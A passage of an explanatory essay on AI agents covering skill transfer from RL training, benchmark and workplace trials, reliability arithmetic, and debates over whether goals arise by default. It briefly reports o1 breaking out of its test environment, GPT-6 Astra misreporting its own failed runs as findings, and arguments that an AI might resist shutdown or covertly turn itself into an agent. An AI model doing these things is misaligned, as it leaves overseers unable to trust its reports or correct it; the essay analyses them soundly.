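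Patel also cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that total RL computing would have to grow about a millionfold to match the gain from one GPT generation. If gains follow the logarithm of computing, the thousandfold increase that Barnett and colleagues describe would deliver half a generation. But Ord based his estimate on a few published charts of OpenAI's reasoning models, which don't show what happens when developers also increase the variety of tasks.

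Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that models' abilities are uneven because models become good at what they get to practise, so their strengths and weaknesses mirror the training data. Programming is the clearest case because the written record of programming is the work itself. For most other work, the record consists of descriptions and advice. Reed compares training on such text to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. His example is the card game Dominion, for which a model can write convincing strategy advice without playing well.

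Reed also points to Mechanize's description of its work, in which one engineer spends a week building an environment to correct one failure seen in a leading model. This is in tension with the company's forecast of general skill. The labor required isn't prohibitive, since 10,000 such environments would take about 200 engineer-years. The method fails only if the list of failures never ends, or if correcting one failure does little to correct others.

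The essay comes with a warning about its own "bombastic claims", and Reed says he may be underrating how well RL generalises. He is doubtful mainly because AI companies have been scaling up RL for more than a year and haven't demonstrated such generalisation. That is a reasonable basis for scepticism, but weaker evidence than a failed experiment.

### What training on one set of tasks does for another

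In DeepSeek's V3.2 experiment, one of the more direct tests, RL on the varied synthetic tasks improved tool use elsewhere, but RL on search and programming did not. This suggests that heavy practice in two valuable areas won't carry over to a third by itself, and that varied training helps. The skill transferred a moderate distance, since the synthetic tasks and the benchmarks both require an agent to use unfamiliar tools to satisfy a user's request.

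In Kang, Suresh and colleagues' *TRACE*, a Stanford system from April 2026, the distance is shorter but the method is easier to follow. The researchers began with a Qwen model of 30 billion parameters and tested it on τ2-Bench, which contains 50 airline and 114 retail tasks where an agent serves a simulated customer and follows company policy. The system then went through four steps:

1. A language model compared the agent's successful and failed attempts and listed the skills that were missing, such as searching a database for the right flight. It kept a skill if its absence showed up in at least 10% of failures and was at least 20 percentage points more common in failures than in successes.
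2. Another language model wrote a synthetic environment for each missing skill, with the benchmark's tools and policies but new customers and records. A program checked each attempt by comparing the final database with the correct one.
3. The researchers ran RL in each environment, using GRPO. They left the original model unchanged and trained a separate small set of additional weights, called an adapter, for each skill.
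4. For each new task, the original model chose which adapter to use, or none.

The pass rate rose from 32.9% to 47.0%. Ordinary RL in the benchmark's own environment, with the same number of attempts, ended 9.2 points lower. The gain on ToolSandBox, a test of tool use with 129 scenarios, was smaller, with perfect scores rising from 19 to 26.

So a model can improve by practising on tasks that aren't in the test. But this is near transfer, because the practice environments copied the test's tools and the researchers chose them by studying the agent's failures there. Kang and colleagues also report that TRACE beat approaches based on broader synthetic data, which don't target a model's particular weaknesses. This gives some support to the piecemeal view. They also found that merging several skills into one model could reduce performance, so they kept the adapters apart. DeepSeek had a similar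 problem when it trained one model on mixed tasks.

Anthropic says that Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, is much better than earlier Claude models at controlling physical robots, including on tasks it has "never explicitly been trained to do". It scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a benchmark with a simulated two-armed robot, compared with 27.6% for Fable 5.1 and 29.8% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. According to Anthropic's announcement, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, the model also outperformed most systems built specifically to control robots.

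If a model trained mainly on text and software did this, the result would seriously weaken the strong form of Reed's argument. But Anthropic's description is about particular robot tasks, and a model could fit it despite having trained on other robot tasks or on related work with images. A 37-point jump between consecutive versions could come from general improvement or from deliberate work on the weakness. Only a controlled experiment that left robot data out of one version would show which.

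The same scores also show how uneven the leading models are. Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6 Astra by 4.4 points on FrontierSWE v2, a programming benchmark, by 10 points on a test of business workflows, and by 35 points on RoboDojo. But OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra more than doubles Fable 5.2's pass rate on a benchmark of legal assignments. OpenAI says it trained the model to produce slides, spreadsheets and documents that follow the conventions of law, sales, finance and accounting. This training, reported eleven months after Patel's essay, is the sort of work on particular skills that Ng describes. The benchmarks have different scales, so the gaps aren't strictly comparable, but two models so close at programming would probably be closer elsewhere if most of their skill came from one general source.

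### Six models at a real workplace

Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work, for which outsiders are unlikely to have built environments. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 17 November 2026) reports that neither those two models nor the four others tested met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra fell short even though they lead the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

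In a round published in October, Epoch gave six slightly older models 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Reviewers graded the results with the rubric they would use for a human employee (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra came closest, with an average of 65%.

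The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, and worse on tasks that required judgement or picking up a pattern from examples. Epoch asked for a graphic and supplied many examples of its house style, but Fable 5.1 produced a chart cluttered with far too much information. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on response length too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. An agent trained to finish a task and submit a result could easily make this mistake, because nothing in the setup raised an error.

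Hong and colleagues caution that meeting 65% of the rubric doesn't mean models are 65% of the way to automating the work, since they may be meeting the easier items. Someone would still have to find and repair every fault, and Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of this work if a person had submitted it. If Epoch drops tasks once models can do them, the test will always contain tasks they can't do. The verdict already excludes a basic chart-making task, which Epoch removed because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. Epoch now partly automates that step.

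The strongest results came in areas where labs have the most environments, which is roughly what we would expect if trained skill spreads only to a limited extent. But the models still met 65% of the criteria, though nobody trained them to be research staff at Epoch. That result fits a strict piecemeal view, in which agents can do only what they have practised, no better than it fits the idea that general skill has already arrived.

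Agents score lower on freelance work but have improved quickly. The Remote Labor Index gives agents real projects in architecture, animation, audio, data analysis and other fields, and human judges compare each result with a paid professional's work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent at the benchmark's release matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 did so on 15.8%, Opus 4.8 on 8.3% and GPT-5.5 on 6.3%. The newer models also had better harnesses, so not all of the improvement comes from training.

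Benchmarks probably overstate how well agents do real work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, points out that tests that a program can mark as passed or failed favour clear-cut tasks over messy work. RL environments have the same bias because they also need an automatic check, so a model's skills can transfer well from its environments to a benchmark without transferring to the job. In programming, for example, Reed notes that project maintainers would reject almost half of the SWE-bench fixes that automatic graders accept.

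Informal trials look better. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick asked the model to turn a tiny USB keyboard with lit keys into a game console, a task for which he could find no public instructions. The model read the code of two apps that control the keyboard, worked out how to set the lights and read the knob, and wrote six games at the first attempt. The device was unfamiliar, but these models are trained more heavily on reading and writing code than on any other skill. Mollick also asked for a business that would earn $20,000 a year with little effort from him. The model screened 22 ideas and read public agendas from 201 local governments to produce a newsletter for equipment sales staff. Sales of the newsletter would be a better test than the quality of the plan. Mollick calls the model "almost" AGI because its ability is still uneven.

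### Learning on the job as a substitute for environments

People learn most of a job by doing it. If agents could learn that way, each workplace would supply the practice and feedback, and developers wouldn't have to simulate the workplace first. A biologist could correct an agent's mistakes with macrophages for a week, and the agent would then know how that laboratory prepares its slides.

Present agents mostly can't learn new skills as they work. Developers fix a model's weights before release, so an agent can learn only from its history and saved files. Developers could get around this in several ways.

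The simplest approach is to keep the weights fixed and rely on notes. A reader who replied to Patel's essay suggested that sufficiently diverse RL might give agents a general ability to enter a new situation, work it out and write down what they learned. Erdil and colleagues expect something similar, and see RL environments as the most plausible way to build a model that can learn from its real-world successes and failures. If they are right, Patel's dilemma is incomplete, because labs might be buying environments to build a model that can learn without them.

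Another approach is to change the weights as the agent works, which researchers call continual learning. Patel relays the researcher Beren Millidge's suggestion that many specialised agents do jobs while a central model periodically trains on what they learned. Patel thinks continual learning will arrive gradually, as in-context learning did after GPT-3, and may take another five to ten years to reach human level. He also expects diminishing returns. The first thousand agents working as consultants would each learn a lot, but the millionth would rarely encounter anything new.

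Evidence for either approach is thin. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show learning from experience, but only within a single game. Epoch AI's EBR-bench, in which models repeatedly play the complex board game Earthborne Rangers, is closer to learning a job. In July, *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported little evidence that models learned from their earlier attempts on the benchmark. That was before GPT-6 Astra's release, so newer models may do better.

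Reed doubts that a lab could perfect continual learning on its own. Researchers need a varied set of real problems to compare learning methods, and he thinks those problems come from deploying agents in the economy.

The reader who replied to Patel also described a third route, in which the developer as a whole learns even if no single agent does. Tens of thousands of agents would report where they fall short. Other agents would build environments for the missing skills, and the next version of the model would train in those environments. Each skill might take a thousand times more practice than a person needs, but the developer could collect that practice in parallel. The reader excluded skills such as winning a war, because nobody can send a thousand copies of an agent into a thousand different wars.

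TRACE is a small working example of that cycle. Each pass of its analysis of the agent's failures took about five minutes, and language models wrote the environments. But it started from a benchmark that marked every attempt as a success or a failure. A customer-service desk might be able to get such marks from its records. A marketing plan may take a year to succeed or fail, and even then it can be hard to tell whether the plan caused the result.

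## Why long tasks demand reliability, and what each gain costs

An agent can have every skill that a job needs and still fail at the job. In METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the explanation offered was that agents often know how to do the single steps but struggle with "stringing together longer sequences of actions". Some simple arithmetic shows why this is hard. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and one wrong step ruins the task, its chance of completing n steps is

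p × p × … × p = pⁿ

At 99% per step, an agent completes a 100-step task about 37% of the time. At 99.9%, it succeeds about 90% of the time.

Real agents can also fix their mistakes, as the one repairing the login bug did after a failed test. Suppose an agent makes an error on a share e of its steps, and notices and fixes a share r of those errors. Then

chance of success = (1 − e × (1 − r))ⁿ

If an agent errs on 1% of steps and repairs 90% of its errors, only 0.1% of steps do lasting damage, so it performs like an agent that gets 99.9% of steps right and repairs nothing. The table shows results for an agent with a fixed 1% error rate, leaving out the extra steps that repairs take.

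| Errors repaired | Success over 100 steps | Success over 500 steps | Steps at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.7% | 69 |
| 50% | 61% | 8% | 138 |
| 90% | 90% | 61% | 693 |
| 95% | 95% | 78% | 1,386 |

On 500-step jobs, this agent would seem useless at a repair rate of 50% and quite capable at 90%, although it makes mistakes just as often. Raising the rate from 90% to 95% doubles the length of job it can do. Better checking can therefore make capable agents seem to arrive suddenly, which may partly explain the abrupt change in coding agents that Karpathy noticed in December 2025.

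### What another nine costs

Engineers often count reliability in nines, so 90% is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three. Karpathy told Patel that progress is a "march of nines" in which each further nine takes the same amount of work, and that a demo that works 90% of the time has only the first. His evidence comes from one project, his five years working on self-driving cars at Tesla, and he gave only a vague count of the team's progress, "maybe three nines or two nines". Patel objected that much of the work on self-driving went into basic perception and common sense, which language models already have. Karpathy wasn't sure how much of this the models have without further work.

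The rule is compatible with fast growth in task length, though Karpathy uses it to argue for long timelines. Each added nine cuts errors tenfold, so an agent can do tasks about ten times as long at the same success rate. Two or three nines in five years means one every 20 to 30 months. With constant effort, task length would double every six to nine months at that rate. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, notes that METR's time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019.

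Under this rule, the growth of task length should speed up if effort grows exponentially. If effort doubles every year, for example, nines arrive twice as fast each year, and the doubling time for task length should fall from seven months to under two within two years. The recent doubling time is about four months, though spending on AI has multiplied.

So either most of that spending doesn't go towards reliability, or each nine costs more than the last. If each nine costs a fixed multiple of the one before, exponential growth in spending would produce steady exponential growth in task length, which roughly matches the chart. If spending stopped growing, task length would keep doubling at a steady rate under Karpathy's rule, but its growth would slow with rising costs. Spending hasn't levelled off, so nobody has been able to test this.

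### Succeeding half the time and four times in five

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR fits a curve for each model that predicts its success on a task from the time a human expert needs. A model's 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which the curve predicts those success rates. On METR's older set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes.

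The simple formula predicts a smaller gap. If the number of steps is proportional to human time, the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, or 93 minutes for Opus 4.5. GPT-5's 80% horizon was also shorter than predicted. Its 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, which implies 44 minutes at 80%, but METR measured 25, according to METR figures relayed in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025).

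METR's repeated runs suggest why. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If every run had a 50% chance of success, all six would agree on only about 3% of tasks, but they agreed on about two-thirds. Most of GPT-5's failures at this length therefore came from tasks it couldn't do at all. The formula can still hold if p differs from task to task, but then a longer horizon partly means that the model has learned new kinds of task, not just become more reliable.

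Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found another departure from the formula. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AIs than tasks that take two minutes, but difficulty rose steadily beyond that. So extending an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

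METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short. Estimates from the published figures vary widely with the method used. For Opus 4.5, extending a curve of METR's type through the 50% and 80% horizons gives about seven seconds, while the simple formula, starting from the 50% horizon, gives about four minutes. METR still expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at a similar rate, because the 50% and 80% horizons have done so.

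In the short run, the 50% and 80% horizons can move separately. Between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon roughly doubled on the older tasks, while the 80% horizon went from 25 minutes to 27. Naam reads METR's chart as showing an 80% horizon of about four hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May 2026, five months after Opus 4.5. That is about nine times as long as Opus 4.5's, and the gain came in the range where Fithian found that length matters.

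METR's move to a larger set of tasks in January 2026 accounts for some of the change. METR (2026) reported that the switch raised its estimate for Opus 4.5 by 11% and for GPT-5 by 55%, far too little to explain a ninefold rise. The individual figures are still rough. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's speeds would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

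### Slower gains on real work

Taken at face value, a ninefold longer horizon is almost a whole nine in five months. Records of agents at work inside AI companies suggest a much slower march. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the share of research tasks that agents completed without help:

| Human time the task would take | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
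| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The simple formula converts these success rates into error rates per hour of work, which fell by almost half in seven months in both rows. At that pace, adding a full nine of reliability, a tenfold cut in errors, would take about two years, close to what Karpathy remembers from Tesla. Two dates are too few to show whether the pace is changing.

The formula again overstates the effect of length. It predicts that doubling a task's length squares the success rate, so 46% should fall to 21%, but agents succeeded 35% of the time. The type of work seems to matter at least as much as length. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

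Naam calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. His OpenAI figure is higher than the company's own because he allows for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. He estimates that extrapolating METR's chart to the newest models gives horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

Some gap is unsurprising. METR's tasks are self-contained and checked automatically, and METR times people new to the project, who may need up to ten times as long as an insider. Researchers may also give agents harder work as the models improve, which would hide some of the progress. Even so, the 80% horizon on METR's tasks is a poor guide to how long an agent can do office work unsupervised.

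### Where long runs go wrong

Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, found that success does fall off as pⁿ, with one value of p for each model. Larger models had a higher p, but it levelled off well below 100%. Mittal projects 24% success on a 100-step business process, which implies that agents get about 98.6% of steps right. To reach 90% success on the whole process, they would have to cut lasting errors about fourteenfold, which is slightly more than one extra nine of reliability.

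Mittal attributes the decline to the number of steps rather than the length of the text the model reads, because limiting the text made performance worse. But *Beyond the Leaderboard* describes web agents that succeeded on 40–50% of short tasks and under 10% of the same tasks when they were placed inside a longer history, even though the model could still see the information it needed. These findings are compatible if old text distracts a model but cutting it removes information the model needs. In that case, p isn't constant.

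The number of steps an agent can handle also varies between kinds of work. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) introduces a benchmark that includes versions of its tasks with increasing numbers of steps. Agents that control a physical or simulated body can fail after a few actions, while web agents can handle a similar number.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traces where the errors in failing runs begin. The median fault occurred 18% of the way through the run, and faults were usually wrong decisions or invented facts about the state of the task. If each step had the same 1% chance of error, the median first error in a failed 100-step run would come around step 38. Early steps therefore seem riskier, probably because the agent is then working out what it has to do. In 37 of 88 runs from one collection, the fault came before the step human reviewers marked as decisive.

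A problem was flagged in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the damage, so r in the formula was zero. However, a study of failures leaves out the runs in which a repair worked, so it can't show how often agents in general recover.

Li and colleagues found that agents responded to 180 of 192 error messages. A failed command returns such a message, but a mistaken belief about the task does not, and each later step can follow sensibly from that belief. GPT-6 Astra made this kind of mistake with the response limit in Epoch AI's trial.

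Software can introduce silent errors too. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, describes how compaction, which shortens the agent's history, can delete a safety rule that the user gave at the start. Compaction keeps whatever seems relevant to the task, and a rule may not seem relevant until the agent breaks it.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* estimates that undoing the agent's work by restoring its own earlier state would have been enough in only 35 of 95 runs. Better checks would catch most of the faults: a separate judge that reads evidence the agent ignored, a fixed statement of the task set at the start, and regular comparison of the agent's beliefs with its surroundings. All of these take extra engineering, and the last two can't wait until the end of the run.

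### When failure is cheap

Many uses don't need higher per-step reliability, because someone can run the agent again. Suppose an agent completes 37% of its 100-step runs and a program can recognise a good result. Five attempts then produce at least one success about 90% of the time, about the same as one attempt would if per-step reliability rose from 99% to 99.9%. Checking along the way also reduces the number of steps. If the task splits into ten equal parts and the agent repeats only the parts that fail, it needs about 111 steps on average, compared with about 273 if it has to repeat the whole task.

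OpenAI's researchers evidently find unreliable agents worth having. In a survey, the median respondent said they would give up 30% of their team's computing to keep coding agents for three months. But at list prices, the median researcher's use of agents reached $2,400 a day in October.

Repeated attempts help less than the formula suggests, because many failures recur. Golubev and colleagues' trained model fixed 39% of bugs in one attempt. It would have fixed 99% in ten attempts if they were independent, but it fixed 58%.

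The argument works best for code with thorough tests, proofs that a program can verify, and searches whose answers are easy to confirm. Karpathy also exempts vibe coding, in which people let a model write casual software without reviewing it closely, but not software that handles personal data, where a single mistake could leak millions of Social Security numbers. An agent that makes payments or emails customers can't fix a mistake by trying again, because the first attempt has already had its effect.

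In other work, checking takes too long. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that work can look finished but contain mistakes that take substantial human effort to correct. If 46% of attempts succeed and each takes an hour to review, a person spends about 2.2 hours reviewing for every good result. Delegating a three-hour task then saves less than an hour.

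Open-ended research is harder still, because even an expert may not be able to tell quickly whether an idea is good. METR published its update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. More runs would have given the staff more designs to read.

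## Whether goals arise without being designed in

The agents in METR's tests and OpenAI's records all worked towards goals that people gave them. Some writers expect agents to appear "by default", and they use the phrase for two different arguments. The incentives argument is that systems that act are so useful that somebody will build them. The by-product argument is that a model that gets good enough at long tasks through training will start to pursue ends, possibly ends that nobody chose. If the by-product argument is right, a developer who wants only a good question-answerer could still end up with an agent.

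*Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AIs "tend to get more driven" as developers train them to be more effective, and that AI labs build agents because it makes business sense. The evidence for drive includes OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. The evidence for the business motive includes a January 2025 forecast by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that agents might "join the workforce" that year. Neither argument supports the other. Altman's forecast is about what companies will sell, and o1 took an unexpected route to a goal that its evaluators had set.

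### Why companies would build agents in any case

Gwern Branwen gave the fullest version of the incentives argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay he first published in 2016. He was answering Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who had proposed that advanced AI could stay in a "tool mode". A tool and an agent both work out which action would best serve some aim, but the tool only displays the answer, as Google Maps displays a route, while the agent carries it out. Karnofsky thought programmers could nearly always have the AI display its answer and let people act on it.

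Half of Gwern's case is economic. If a person's approval takes half of a trading system's time per decision, even an infinitely fast program can only double the system's speed. More generally, if people take a share h of the total time, the largest possible speed-up is 1/h, so keeping them involved sacrifices more potential speed as the software improves. People also get worse at checking. In chess contests between teams of humans and programs, humans at first chose most of the moves, but from about 2007 a growing share of the wins came from human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking the wrong square. Customers also mostly want the result. For example, they want to reach their destination without driving more than they want excellent directions.

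Gwern also argues that choosing actions makes a system better at learning. Suppose a chemical spoils above some temperature between 0 and 100 degrees, and a program has to find that temperature to within one degree. If it is given measurements taken at random temperatures, it needs about 100 of them. If it picks each temperature itself and halves the remaining range every time, it needs seven. For an error of ε, the number of measurements falls from roughly 1/ε to roughly log(1/ε).

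Gwern finds the same advantage at many levels. A network can choose which parts of its input to process, how long to compute, and which examples to train on next. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, first learned to predict human players' moves, but became superhuman only by playing against itself.

He also offers what he calls a trivial proof that the best agent is never worse than the best tool. An agent can always choose to only answer questions, in which case it does as well as a tool, and it does better where acting helps. So anyone who sticks to tools will lose to competitors who use agents.

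The proof is the weakest part of Gwern's argument because it compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, while companies choose among systems they can afford to train and are willing to take responsibility for. Gwern partly concedes this, noting that his agent needs enough data to learn when not to act, and that agents are harder to implement and can need much more computing. The technical half of the argument also uses the word "action" very broadly. A network that decides which part of a photograph to examine is making a choice, but that doesn't bring it closer to pursuing an outcome in the world.

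Every step of Gwern's argument involves a human decision, such as a firm removing the human approver or a lab paying for RL because its customers prefer agents. The argument therefore predicts that people will build agents deliberately, and it has held up well, given what labs now spend on RL environments. It is compatible with Krueger's view that agents need engineering, but it doesn't predict how long that engineering will take.

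In *Reframing Superintelligence*, K. Eric Drexler (2019) instead expected advanced AI to arrive as a large collection of services, each with a bounded job, such as translating a document or testing a design. Services could also develop new services. A firm could then automate nearly everything it does without running any system that pursues a long-term aim of its own. Gwern lists the work in his essay as an argument that narrow tools will win economically despite the benefits of agency.

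Present-day products fit both descriptions. Gwern would count a coding agent that repairs the login bug as an agent because it acts on the world, but like one of Drexler's services, it has one job and stops when the job is done. Drexler's account is weakest on who combines the services. If a person does it, that person becomes the slow step in Gwern's arithmetic, and the firm has a reason to give that job to an AI too. Users already give agents broader assignments, such as Mollick's request for a business that would earn $20,000 a year.

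### Whether competence at long tasks brings goals with it

*Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, a 2023 post by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes the best-known argument that goals arise as a by-product of capability. Long tasks, such as large engineering projects, involve surprises. A system that drifted towards a new target after each surprise would rarely finish, so a system that finishes reliably must keep returning to the same target. Soares calls this "wanting" in the behaviourist sense, which implies nothing about feelings. We don't say that a blender wants apples, but we might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry and filled itself with apples.

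Soares concludes that it would be contradictory, or at least extremely surprising, for an AI to succeed at long tasks without acting more as though it wants things. He also claims, with what he says is even less argument, that an AI may pursue a different target from the one it was trained on. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but humans want good meals and admiring friends, and they invented birth control. An AI that had picked up the wrong target in this way and was good at getting around obstacles would treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle.

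The claim about long tasks is close to true by definition, as Soares says himself. Critics of the post argued that the alarming conclusion also depends on the AI keeping its goal when the user asks for something else. A language model run in a loop will work around obstacles to whatever the user asks for, so it "wants" things by Soares's definition, but anyone can change what it wants by editing the prompt. The usual arguments about AI risk require a goal that the operator can't see or can't reset.

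Defenders of Soares answered that nobody can write out a full plan in advance when the world is unpredictable. A plan for a biology project would need a branch for every possible experimental result, so the system has to keep running and reinterpret its aim as results come in. That seems right, but a harness already allows this by asking the model for one action at a time. One critic imagined a six-month project in which a person rates each hour of the AI's work by how promising it looks. Training on those ratings would push the AI towards actions that please the rater rather than towards the outcome six months away. Nobody knows whether a system trained this way would do long projects as well as one trained on outcomes.

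Another critic tried to settle the matter by predicting, with 70% confidence, that by December 2025 AI would write novels that won at least half of blind comparisons with random novels from a bookshop. If that happened, they were 85% confident that a system about as tool-like as GPT-4 could do it. But the dispute was about tool-likeness, which they didn't know how to define in a way Soares's side would accept.

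Even if Soares is right about wanting, disaster doesn't necessarily follow, and a later review of his post lists some ways to avoid it. An AI might want to act with integrity more than it wants to complete its task, as many people do. Developers might build it so that its pursuit of goals doesn't extend to turning on its operators. Or people might decline to build such systems, which depends on the incentives Gwern describes.

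In *Tools want to become agents*, Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, also argued that a tool AI could become an agent without being designed as one. In his scenario, someone asks a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources available. One of those resources is the tool itself, which is clever and could run continuously, so for almost any goal the best plan is some version of "turn me into an agent AI with that goal". A less blunt plan could involve people consulting the tool so often, and following its advice so closely, that it becomes an agent in effect.

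This argument depends on the tool counting itself among the resources and considering changes to itself. Google Maps searches over roads, so it can't propose turning itself into an agent. One commenter suggested telling the tool to achieve X and stop, and Armstrong's side replied that the tool could suggest a plan that makes it an agent and then stop. Someone must still carry out that plan. If a user asks an assistant how to keep an inbox clear, it may well recommend running an agent on the inbox, but the user can see the recommendation and refuse it. This would be dangerous only if the tool hid what its plan involved, and Armstrong's argument doesn't explain why it would, beyond saying that this depends on the tool's programmed preferences. A reply in the comments, apparently by Armstrong, says that the argument holds in a toy setup and that working out how far it generalises is a much longer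 project.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Joseph Carlsmith (2022) gave three reasons to expect AI systems that make plans in pursuit of objectives: such planning is useful for many tasks, the most efficient ways of developing capable systems may involve it, and it may arise as a by-product of sophisticated thinking. In principle, developers control whether the first two reasons lead to planning systems, because they choose which products and methods to use. The third reason is the least certain because it relies on a guess about how advanced cognition must work.

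Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, made the case for goals arising without design depend more on training. In *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), he broke goal-directed agency into traits such as planning, coherence and the scale of the outcomes a system cares about, and argued that training could produce them to different degrees. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), he, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann argued that a model trained by RL on many tasks may learn goals that carry over to new situations, because a goal that helps on most tasks is reinforced more often than a trick that helps on one. It is doubtful, though, that what helps on most tasks has to be a goal of the model's own, since working out what the instructions ask for and doing it is also useful on nearly every task.

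Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, argued in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) that "goal-directedness" covers a wide range, from systems that usually act sensibly towards an end to systems that would sacrifice anything for it. Economic pressure plausibly favours the mild kind. A company wants a purchasing agent that finds good prices, not one that commits fraud to save another 2%. Arguments for catastrophe generally need much stronger goal-directedness, so showing that useful systems will be somewhat goal-directed isn't enough. Her objection leaves open where a particular model falls on that range, which researchers have started to measure.

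### Persistence that comes from the loop

Another reply to Soares is that the loop may supply the persistence, so the whole system keeps returning to a target while the model inside it only answers the next question. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *Push Your Agent*. They asked agents for a fixed number of easy items, such as 50 files in a software project that match a description. A program checked each submission, and an agent succeeded only if it found enough different valid items within its step limit. Because each item was easy, most failures came from stopping early or repeating work.

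Cai and colleagues kept the models and 36 tasks fixed and changed the software. The plain loop carried out whatever the model requested. A gated loop also kept the run from ending before the target was met. The tracking loop also recorded which items the agent had submitted and which pages it had seen, removed duplicates, and moved the search on to new pages. They also tried the plain loop with two general-purpose memory systems.

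| Tasks completed, in % (two versions of each setup) | Plain loop | Gated loop | Tracking loop | Plain loop with general memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 3 and 8 | 8 and 3 | 72 and 72 | 0 and 6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 31 and 31 | 33 and 39 | 72 and 72 | 44 and 47 |
| GPT-5.4 | 31 and 17 | 47 and 22 | 69 and 78 | 72 and 72 |

With the tracking loop, the weakest model did about as well as the strongest. Forbidding the agent to quit helped much less, since an agent that can't stop may resubmit the same files. On a harder set, where each item needed a small repair or check, no model finished any task with the plain or gated loop. The tracking loop raised completion rates to 50% for GPT-4.1 mini, 29% for GPT-4.1 and 25% for GPT-5.4.

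This is good evidence that software can supply persistence. In the tracking loop, the target is a number in a program, and the owner can change it. Such a system meets Soares's definition of wanting even though the model itself retains nothing.

The memory column complicates this, though, because GPT-5.4 did as well with general-purpose notes as with a purpose-built tracker, while GPT-4.1 mini barely benefited from the notes. Stronger models therefore seem to keep themselves on track more, which is roughly the trend Soares expects. This also fits Qin and colleagues' finding that base and post-trained models differed greatly in how often they finished a job.

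Commercial agents haven't closed the gap either. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.4 completed many of the tasks that asked for 50 items, but each completed only three of the nine that asked for 100. Telling them to keep a checklist didn't help. The tracking loop works only where a program can check each item as it arrives. On a research project with no such checker, the model has to judge its own progress, so Soares's argument still holds for the tasks he cared about most.

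### How hard models pursue the goals they are given

An agent can fail at a task because it lacks the skill or because it doesn't use the skill it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, defined goal-directedness as the tendency to use one's available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. Their score compares three averages:

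goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (result with full use of own skills − random result)

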